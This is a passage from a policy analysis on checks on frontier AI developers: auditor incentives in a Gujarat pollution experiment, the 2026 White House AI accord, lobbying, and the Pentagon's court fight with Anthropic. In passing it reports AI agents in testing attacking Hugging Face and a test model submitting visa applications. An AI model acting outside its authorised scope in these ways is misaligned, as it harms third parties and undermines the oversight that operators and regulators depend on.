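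- The regulator assigned auditors to factories at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of about a fifth of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements had been accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke. The researchers' own measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which suggests that auditors invented numbers that would satisfy the regulator without attracting attention.

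Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they too were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. They had reason to, because the regulator could close factories far over the limit.

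The experiment introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. A government that adopts only one cannot assume it will get a third of the benefit. For instance, an auditor who is guaranteed a fee and faces no re-checks might do no work.

### What the states have adopted

| | Gujarat's new system | California's 2026 laws | Illinois's SB 315 | California's November proposals |
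|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the audit compulsory? | Yes | No | Yes, every year from 2028 | Yes |
| Who chooses the auditor? | The regulator, at random | The company | The company | Possibly the state |
| Who pays? | A central fund | The company, whatever the result | The company | Companies, with a surcharge for public computing |
| Who sees the findings? | The regulator | The company | The company and state officials, with a public summary | The state, without redactions |
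| Does anyone repeat the auditor's work? | Yes, about a fifth of readings | No routine re-checks | No routine re-checks | No routine re-checks announced |

Neither state has adopted random assignment, central payment or routine re-checks. California bans fees that depend on the result, which removes the most direct incentive for leniency, but an auditor on a fixed fee still has reason to be lenient because the company can hire someone else next year. Rif Saurous of METR told California senators in October that auditors feel this "soft pressure".

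The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently of the companies. Its funding would have to cover computing as well as salaries. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) notes that METR relied on free credits from OpenAI to study the Hugging Face attack.

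Scholl accepts that random assignment would reduce the conflict of interest, but he thinks it would also remove the competition that is supposed to produce better tests. Random assignment and competition are less incompatible than he suggests. Verifiers could compete for licences, and the state could send more work to those whose findings held up when someone else repeated their tests. They would then compete on accuracy rather than on pleasing developers. Gujarat's bonus for accuracy worked on a similar principle.

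### Why an AI audit is harder to re-check

That arrangement needs some way to tell who was accurate. In Gujarat, an engineer could put a probe into the same chimney and compare the result with a legal limit. Emissions vary from day to day, so one mismatch proved little, but an auditor whose readings were always lower than the engineer's was probably cheating. If engineers re-check a fifth of readings at random, an auditor who falsifies ten of them has a chance of

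1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

that they will re-check at least one.

There is no agreed way to measure whether an AI model is dangerous. Two careful teams may use different tests and judge the model's borderline answers differently, so a regulator cannot conclude that one team was dishonest just because they disagree. The developer may also have changed the model or its safeguards between the two tests.

Another difficulty is that only a handful of companies train frontier models. With hundreds of factories, the researchers could see a suspicious cluster of readings just below the limit, but a regulator of AI companies would have too few audits to find such a pattern. Random assignment would also achieve little if only three or four organisations were qualified to do the audits and one of them had business ties to the developer.

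A state could still re-check parts of an audit, because some of the claims in every audit have a definite answer. A second team can look up whether the developer ran every test in its safety framework, whether an incident in the security logs appears in the report to the state, and whether someone has counted a missing survey response as a "no". The team can also put the same questions to a saved copy of the model. An auditor who expected a random fifth of these claims to be re-checked would have good reason to get them right.

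These are mostly the compliance questions that Illinois's auditors will have to answer, so Illinois could add re-checks without waiting for better science. The re-checks would not show whether the developer had chosen the right tests. A state could commission and publish two independent assessments of that question, so that the developer's preferred auditor would not be the only one to judge it.

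## The White House accord of 2026 and the US Congress

The federal government also responded to the break-ins of 2026 with a plan for auditors, but no law backs it. On 29 September, President Donald Trump and executives of six technology companies signed a one-page document in which the companies promised to control their own systems and have outsiders review the controls. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as formalised self-regulation. The government deferred to the companies on how to make AI safe, which they know most about, but it also let them choose who would judge whether they had succeeded.

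### What the companies promised

The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the accord's text, which consists mainly of four "layers of controls and audits".

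| Layer | What each company promised | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor what its models can do and whether they act as intended, especially around hacking and biological and chemical threats, and to keep them out of computer systems they were not meant to enter | How dangerous a model must be before the company has to act |
| Internal checking | To have a team confirm that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | How fast staff must fix them, and whether the team can halt a training run |
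| Outside review | To work with an independent auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls | Who qualifies, what they may see, who pays them and who reads the results |
| Board oversight | To have an independent committee of directors receive reports from the internal teams and the outside reviewers, and ensure that managers fix problems | What makes a director independent, and what the committee can do if managers refuse |

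The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four layers into law "over time". They did not promise to publish the audits, report incidents to the government or stop work on a model that failed a check. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method.

Some of these promises required little change from the signatories. OpenAI already had a Safety and Security Committee, and Anthropic's board had a committee on safety and risk. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace any director whose view of safety he dislikes, even one who is formally independent.

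Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. A company that broke it would face bad publicity and perhaps the president's anger, which a company with federal contracts would take seriously. Because the president's reaction depends on one person's opinion of the company, a president could overlook a breach by a friendly company and punish an unfriendly one that had kept its word.

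The accord may still have an indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can sue companies that deceive the public, and it has often treated broken privacy promises as deception. A first offence usually leads to an order, and the FTC can seek large fines if the company breaks it, as it did with Facebook, which agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019. The FTC might respond similarly if a developer falsely claimed to have hired an independent auditor. It would be much harder to prove that a developer's controls were not "robust", the word the signatories used.

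### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, using the term he prefers to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research.

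Clayton is a corporate lawyer with no background in technology, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). But he knows about audits because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020. American law requires listed companies to have their accounts audited, and the commission oversees a public board that inspects the audit firms. The accord has no equivalent of the audit requirement or the inspections.

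The charter the Force adopted on 15 October gave it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of the risks from the president's science advisers and, according to the White House, discussed no new laws or rules. Its leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action". Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

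Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about break-ins and other failures. By 12 November, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, he had reported progress on national standards for these warnings but had not announced any. The system may prove to be the most useful part of the Force's work, given how late AI companies had disclosed some of their break-ins.

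On 3 December the Force met the six companies to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of what they agreed:

- By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place.
- By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum internal standards for those controls.
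- By the same date, it would "aim to" have its board committee meet to review compliance with the accord.

These dates are an improvement on a document that had none, but a company could hire its auditor a month before writing the standards the auditor is supposed to apply. Each company also writes its own standards, so one company's could be much weaker than another's. A committee of the company's own directors reviews compliance. In Bovens's terms, each company has agreed to act mostly as its own forum, although the Force could become a real forum if it demanded the auditors' reports.

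### The administration's reasons

Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". He thinks America can deal with the dangers of AI better if it leads, and that China will not wait. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already called winning the race a national security and economic imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*. Trump has promised not to "stifle" AI, which he expects to bring more growth than the Industrial Revolution did. He also argues that existing law enforcement can deal with people who misuse it.

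The argument about China is strongest against a long pause by American companies alone, and much weaker against a rule defining an independent auditor. METR's $71 million in new commitments was less than a thousandth of what Anthropic raised when it sold shares in November. Better audits would therefore not cost enough to lose a race with China, unless the auditors found something that justified a delay, which the government would presumably want to know about.

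Existing law is also a poor fit for that summer's attack on Hugging Face. Federal hacking law mostly punishes people who break into a computer intentionally, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the attack.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, objects to regulation for a different reason. He supported the idea of slowing down, but told the companies to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission" to do so, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The pauses of August and September needed no law, but a company that will slow down only if its rivals do needs some way to verify that they have.

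Supporters of light regulation have welcomed the accord with some reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considers the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start".

### The critics and their interests

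Avani Desai runs Schellman, a company that assesses other companies' security and sells accredited reviews of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that a developer could keep the promise of an independent assessment without hiring a rigorous evaluator. It could, for example, hire the company that had helped design its controls, or leave its worst risks out of the contract. A customer who saw a favourable report might not realise how little it covered. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent review of their work.

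Desai would profit if her advice became policy, because accreditation would send business to companies that are already accredited. Fortune, which published the article, disclosed this. This interest may also explain why she says little about who should pay the assessor, which the Gujarat experiment suggests matters at least as much as the assessor's qualifications.

Evaluators' recent experience still supports her main point. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological threats, agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got only four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to narrow its work, yet OpenAI could truthfully say that an outsider had tested the model. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI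 in 2024 and now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and that only a legal requirement would change this.

Other critics object to voluntary measures in general. In June 2026 Trump had signed an earlier order that set up an AI working group. The president of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called that order an important step but said that "voluntary frameworks are not enough" (*FLI President on the White House Executive Order*, 2026).

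### What politicians stand to gain

Stigler's theory would predict an agreement like this one, and the companies have the money to seek it. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said it had raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections in 2026. Brockman, who signed the accord beside the president in 2026, had also given $25 million with his wife in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main committee supporting Trump.

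In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards. Leading the Future and Meta, on the other side, had together raised or planned to spend more than nine times as much.

None of this shows that donations bought the accord. Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety on his first day back in office in January 2025, months before Brockman's gift, so Brockman was probably rewarding a position that Trump already held. Shakeel Hashim, editor of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, doubts that such committees decide many elections. In the newsletter's *A deal not worth making* (October 2025), he compared Leading the Future with Fairshake, a committee that spent more than $130 million for the cryptocurrency industry in 2024. He found only weak evidence that Fairshake had changed election results and thought much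 of its influence came from marketing.

However, a committee can succeed without changing any election results. A representative who believes that a vote for strict rules might bring $5 million of hostile advertising has a reason to vote against them, even if the advertising would probably fail. If enough representatives think this way, the committee never has to spend the money, and researchers who look only at election results will find no effect.

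The companies also lobby politicians between elections. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $720,000. Meta spent about $24 million, much of it on issues other than AI.

The government is also a customer of AI firms. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Weeks later OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for a dollar. On the day of the accord, Trump launched America.gov, an AI-powered website for federal services. Once thousands of officials rely on a model, an order to withdraw it disrupts the government's own work, so the government has more to lose from strict enforcement. As a large customer, the government can demand safety terms, but it can do that in a contract and did not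 need the accord.

#### Advice that Congress gave up

Members of Congress also depend on the industry for information. From 1972 they had their own source of technical advice, the Office of Technology Assessment, which studied subjects from nuclear power to computer security. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans from Congress oversaw it. In 1995 a new Republican majority stopped funding the office to save about $20 million a year, roughly a sixth of what Leading the Future raised in 2025.

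The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, has rebuilt some of this capacity since 2019. The loss of the older office explains less of Congress's inaction on AI than people sometimes claim. California and Illinois have passed AI laws without such an office, and Congress could have done the same if enough members had wanted to.

The White House has made the shortage of information worse by not publishing its framework for reviewing frontier models. In September a coalition of groups asked it to release the framework, because members of Congress were trying to write rules on the same subject (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). The coalition also argued that the public needs to be able to oversee the government's reviews. Congress can demand the framework, though an office of its own could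 not have told it what the unpublished document contained.

### Who can question the companies

Congressional committees can force witnesses to testify and hand over documents, which METR could not do when it investigated OpenAI. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Hawley belongs to Trump's party, so Republicans are not united behind self-regulation. An inquiry can establish who knew what in May, but a senator cannot fine a company or order it to change.

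The FTC can do more. An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, and Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. But Ferguson, the agency's chairman, also helps lead the Force, which depends on the same companies' cooperation. If the FTC found that one of them had misled the public, he would have to decide whether to bring a case that might reflect badly on the president's accord. He would also know that Trump dismissed the agency's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025.

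The Justice Department announced its own AI task force on 5 November. The task force will coordinate prosecutions and act as the department's contact with Clayton's group. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will also advise on bills that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", which gives prosecutors a say in how much regulation they will have to enforce.

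Voters are the last check, and by October they were putting growing pressure on members of Congress to curb or slow AI. The accord came five weeks before the midterm elections of 3 November, and its first deadlines came eight weeks after them. Candidates could praise or condemn the accord, but voters could not know by election day whether it had worked.

### Federal bills and the override of state laws

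Exactly a year before the accord, Hawley and the Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, and would fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. Unlike the accord, the bill specifies who does the testing and what happens to a company that will not cooperate. But when Clayton took over the Force in October 2026, Congress had not passed this bill or any other broad law on AI.

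Much of the fight in Washington has instead been about whether Congress should override (or "pre-empt") state laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the department announced it on 9 January 2026. A newer task force in the department has since taken over its work.

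The White House (2026) also proposed a national framework that would have Congress override state laws it considers too burdensome. The framework was still only a proposal in July 2026. A president cannot repeal a state law by order, so SB 53 and similar laws remain in force unless Congress or a court overturns them.

There is a good argument for one national law. A model trained in California is used everywhere, so a company may have to comply with many state laws with different definitions and deadlines, and voters in Ohio have no say over rules that California effectively sets for them. But this argument doesn't support the 2025 ban, which would have displaced state laws without putting a federal law in their place.

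In 2025 the policy writers Dean Ball and Anton Leicht urged AI safety campaigners to accept a broad override of state laws in exchange for federal rules on frontier models. They thought the campaigners should settle quickly, because the industry's political committees were growing and the public would soon care more about children and jobs than about catastrophes. Hashim thought this was a bad deal. He argued that a later attempt would probably need 60 votes in the Senate, and that each exception added to win over Democrats would lose Republicans. By accepting the deal, campaigners would also betray allies they would need again. He preferred a narrow trade in which Congress would override state laws only on frontier safety and pass federal rules on the same subject.

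Hashim agreed with Leicht that other issues would probably draw attention away from frontier safety. Instead, the break-ins of 2026 drew attention to it, which strengthened the campaigners' position and made waiting look wise. The break-ins also gave the companies a new reason to want a national settlement before more states copied Illinois.

### Whether the accord helps or delays a law

Defenders of the accord can say that the companies signed it within weeks of the break-ins, while Congress might have argued for years. Critics fear it will make the problem look solved and so let Congress put off a law. Both could be right, and an example with invented numbers helps compare the two effects.

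Suppose that a good law would remove half of some risk and has a 40% chance of passing. Without an accord, the expected reduction is 20%. Now suppose that the accord removes a tenth of the risk until a law replaces it, but changes the chance of a law to *q*. The expected reduction is then

50*q* + 10(1 − *q*) = 10 + 40*q* per cent,

which is better than 20% as long as *q* is above 25%. If the accord removes only a fiftieth of the risk, *q* has to stay above 37.5%. A weak accord is therefore worth having only if it hardly affects the chance of a law.

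In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House, and others joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on their public disclosures. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI had the highest at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some companies may have done more than they disclosed, but outsiders cannot tell. Outsiders will also be unable to tell whether companies are complying with the 2026 accord if its signatories keep their audits private.

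The evidence on whether voluntary commitments delay legislation is mixed. Congress passed no general AI safety law in the three years after the 2023 commitments, though it might not have passed one anyway. The biologists' rules of the 1970s helped to persuade Congress not to legislate on recombinant DNA. In California, voluntary action seems to have made legislation easier. Developers had already published safety frameworks when SB 53 made them compulsory, so it was difficult to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet. The accord could help Congress in the same way, because companies that have hired auditors and formed board committees will find it harder to claim in 2027 that such measures are impossible.

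The accord is probably better than nothing if state laws survive and Congress keeps working on its own legislation. It would do damage if Congress overrode those laws in exchange for it. From 2028, Illinois's attorney general will be able to read the audit of every large developer. If Congress removed that access and relied on the accord instead, a company could show its audit only to its own directors.

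## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic: courts as a check on government

Four days before Anthropic signed the White House accord, it lost an appeal against the same administration. The case began when the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use its Claude models. Most of the checks described so far restrain companies that take risks with other people's safety. Governments can also misuse their power over companies, and in this dispute only judges could stop such misuse.

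### The two limits

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out the facts that neither side contested. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms had always barred the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using Claude or shut it off.

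At first the Pentagon did not treat the limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of those limits. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered his department to put a similar term into every AI contract.

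Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who later helped lead the Super Intelligence Force. Amodei wrote that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated when they wrote existing laws. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

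On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods for national defence. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to the military and the second treated it as indispensable. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, and the government responded within days:

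- President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out.
- Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.
- On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws.

Anthropic told the court that these measures could cost it "multiple billions of dollars" in 2026. Even $2 billion would be ten times the most it could have earned from its agreement with the Pentagon.

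### Who decides what the military may do

In April, Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that authority over military operations belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Joel Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but says that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael also claimed that Anthropic had once suggested officials could phone the company for an exception to one of its limits.

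This argument is serious because voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and if every supplier added its own limits, a few executives would be making military policy. People who object to AI companies regulating themselves should be uneasy about that too.

Anthropic agreed that the Pentagon makes military decisions, but argued that a supplier may choose what to sell and on what terms, and that the government may not punish it for those terms or for defending them in public. A customer who dislikes the terms can go elsewhere, and Hegseth had said he had many other suppliers who raised no such concerns.

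Whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon is mostly a question of fact, and Anthropic probably knows more about that than a general does. But Anthropic has no special authority on how much surveillance Americans should accept, which is largely a question of value. Even if the Pentagon was right about both, that was only a reason to change supplier, not to stop a company that makes army boots from using Claude to write its advertisements. Cowen had predicted that officials who felt shut out of AI would "lunge" at the industry, and Hegseth's ban on trade fits that description.

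### Two laws and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. It challenged his use of the first, which Congress passed in 2011, in the federal district court in San Francisco. Challenges under the second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision | Effect |
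|---|---|---|---|
| 26 March | San Francisco | Temporary order for Anthropic | Suspends Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on trade and the designation under the 2011 law |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refuses to suspend the designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but other agencies can use it |
| 27 August | San Francisco | Final judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Holds the measures in that case unlawful |
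| 25 September | D.C. Circuit, by two votes to one | Upholds the designation under the 2018 law | The Pentagon can remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work |

Lin ruled for Anthropic on three main grounds, the first of which was freedom of speech. A company that claims retaliation must show that its speech was protected, that the government's action would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the action. The government can then win by proving it would have done the same anyway. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael, in his memo justifying the designation, complained of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Yet the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin did not believe Michael would have written this to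 a suspected saboteur.

The second ground was due process, which usually requires the government to give notice and hear a reply before it takes away a legal right. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation. Anthropic could have explained that this was impossible, but it learned of the claim only after suing.

Lin also held that the designation broke the 2011 law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. She thought that openly insisting on a contract term was nothing like sabotage. Officials had also failed to explain why milder measures would not work. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the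 Pentagon free to stop buying Claude.

The 2018 law is broader and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law but rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and due process.

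Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think the 2018 law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. Her reading seems better, because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and on the majority's reading any of them could be a supply chain risk. The majority can reply that Congress wrote "any person", and that an official must also find the exclusion necessary for national security. But the need for that finding restrains the Pentagon only if judges are willing to examine whether it is justified.

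On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that companies would stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). By 20 November the court had not decided. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since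 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

### How far judges defer on national security

Judges defer to the executive on national security because it has better information about threats and because a mistaken court order could lead to deaths. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing the military's supply of AI during a conflict, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

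The Supreme Court has not said clearly how far this deference goes. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), it upheld a ban on travel from several mostly Muslim countries despite the president's hostile remarks about Muslims, because the government had given a plausible security reason. A year later, in *Department of Commerce v. New York*, it rejected an official's reason for adding a question to the census because the reason seemed contrived. According to an article in Just Security, the two decisions support different outcomes when an agency gives national security as a doubtful reason for its action. Lin relied on the census case. The D.C. Circuit's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's fears.

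The government also argued that courts should defer most when an agency makes predictions within its special expertise. Judges developed this standard for technical regulators. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when licensing reactors, that permanently buried waste would release no radiation. Nobody could test that assumption directly, but the commission had studied the subject for years and held public hearings. The Pentagon's case, by contrast, rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. Courts have much less reason to defer when an agency has the authority to make a technical judgment but hasn't done the technical work.

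### Chevron and Loper Bright

Judges also had to decide what the two laws meant. For forty years they often left that question to agencies too. In *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), the Environmental Protection Agency had allowed a factory to count all its equipment as one "source" of pollution. A company could change one machine without a strict permit if the factory's total emissions did not rise much. The Supreme Court upheld this using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the law was silent or ambiguous, the court accepted any reasonable reading by the agency, even if the judges would have preferred another.

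The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). A federal agency had required herring-fishing companies to pay for the observers who travelled on their boats. The law clearly allowed observers and made some other fisheries pay for them, but it did not say whether herring companies had to. The six justices in the majority held that judges must decide for themselves what a law means, though they may give weight to an agency's view if it is persuasive. Judges still defer to agencies on many questions of fact and policy, and Congress can expressly give an agency discretion to define a term.

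Suppose Congress required an independent safety test before a company "deploys" a dangerous AI model, and an agency ruled that letting the company's own staff use the model counts as deployment. Under *Chevron*, courts would have upheld the rule if the word was ambiguous and the agency's reading was reasonable. Now a judge who thinks "deploys" means releasing a model to customers would strike down the rule, even if the agency had strong evidence that internal use is dangerous. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, so whether the law covers a similar incident could depend on what "deploys" means. Congress could avoid the problem by writing "deploys, as the agency defines it", though courts would still decide the limits of the agency's power to define the word.

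Supporters of the change say that interpreting laws is a judge's job, and that an agency should not decide the limits of its own power. Under *Chevron*, an agency could also reverse its interpretation of a law after each election. Deference could also lead to looser rules. In *Chevron*, industry won against an environmental group, and a captured agency could have used the same deference to protect the companies it regulated.

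The main objection is that judges know less than agencies do. When the Supreme Court heard the case, Justice Elena Kagan used AI as an example of a subject on which Congress could not foresee every question and would want experts to fill the gaps. Hundreds of judges may also fill those gaps differently. In *Chevron in the Circuit Courts* (2017), Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker found that agencies won 77% of the time when appeals courts applied *Chevron* and 39% when they gave no deference. Some of the difference probably arose because judges applied *Chevron* where the agency already had a good case, but it is large enough to suggest that agencies will now lose more often.

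For AI, the change mostly moves work to Congress, which has to write more precise laws or say openly that it is leaving a choice to an agency. This is better for democratic control, but the work is harder for Congress because it closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995.

After the end of *Chevron* deference, the D.C. Circuit's majority read the 2018 law for itself but still chose the broad meaning, which went against Anthropic. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

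### What the courts could check

The lawsuit brought out Michael's memo and his emails with Amodei, so Lin could compare the government's reasons with its own records. Under questioning, the government conceded that no law allowed Hegseth's ban on trade with Anthropic. It also stopped claiming that the company could switch Claude off during an operation. This scrutiny depended partly on the government's choices, because the 2011 law lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation and restricts court review when it does. A more careful administration might have kept its reasons secret, although an article in Lawfare argues that Anthropic had several ways around the restriction on review.

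Courts also act late. Several agencies began cutting off Claude on the day of Trump's order, and Lin suspended the order 27 days later. By then, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute. A company with less money might have accepted the Pentagon's terms long before a judge could rule, and rivals may now keep their objections private.

The judges had no engineers of their own. Lin learned how Claude works mainly from statements by Anthropic's employees. She accepted these because the government offered no evidence against them. Katsas emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, while Lin found that the two disputed limits existed only in the contract. Both could be right, because training does affect what Claude will do. In 2025, for example, the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and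 Prevention. An independent engineer could have tested whether the Pentagon's version refused the disputed tasks.

Judges can also rule only on claims that somebody brings. Anthropic could sue because it stood to lose money, but no potential target of the surveillance took part in the case. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Neither court had to decide whether any company's model was reliable enough to control a weapon.

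## Government testers and regulators in the UK, the US and the EU

A government that employs specialists can test a model itself, while the judges in the Pentagon case had to rely on what each side told them about Claude. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the European Commission's AI Office all work on how to test advanced models, but only the AI Office has legal power over the companies that make them.

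| | UK AI Security Institute | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main job | Tests advanced models and studies their risks | Works on testing methods and standards | Enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models |
| Legal right to examine a model | None, so the developer has to agree | None, so the developer has to agree | Yes, since August 2026, with fines for refusal |
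| What it publishes | Its own findings, sometimes with the models' names | Guidance on testing | News of enforcement, at first without naming the companies it questioned |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU |

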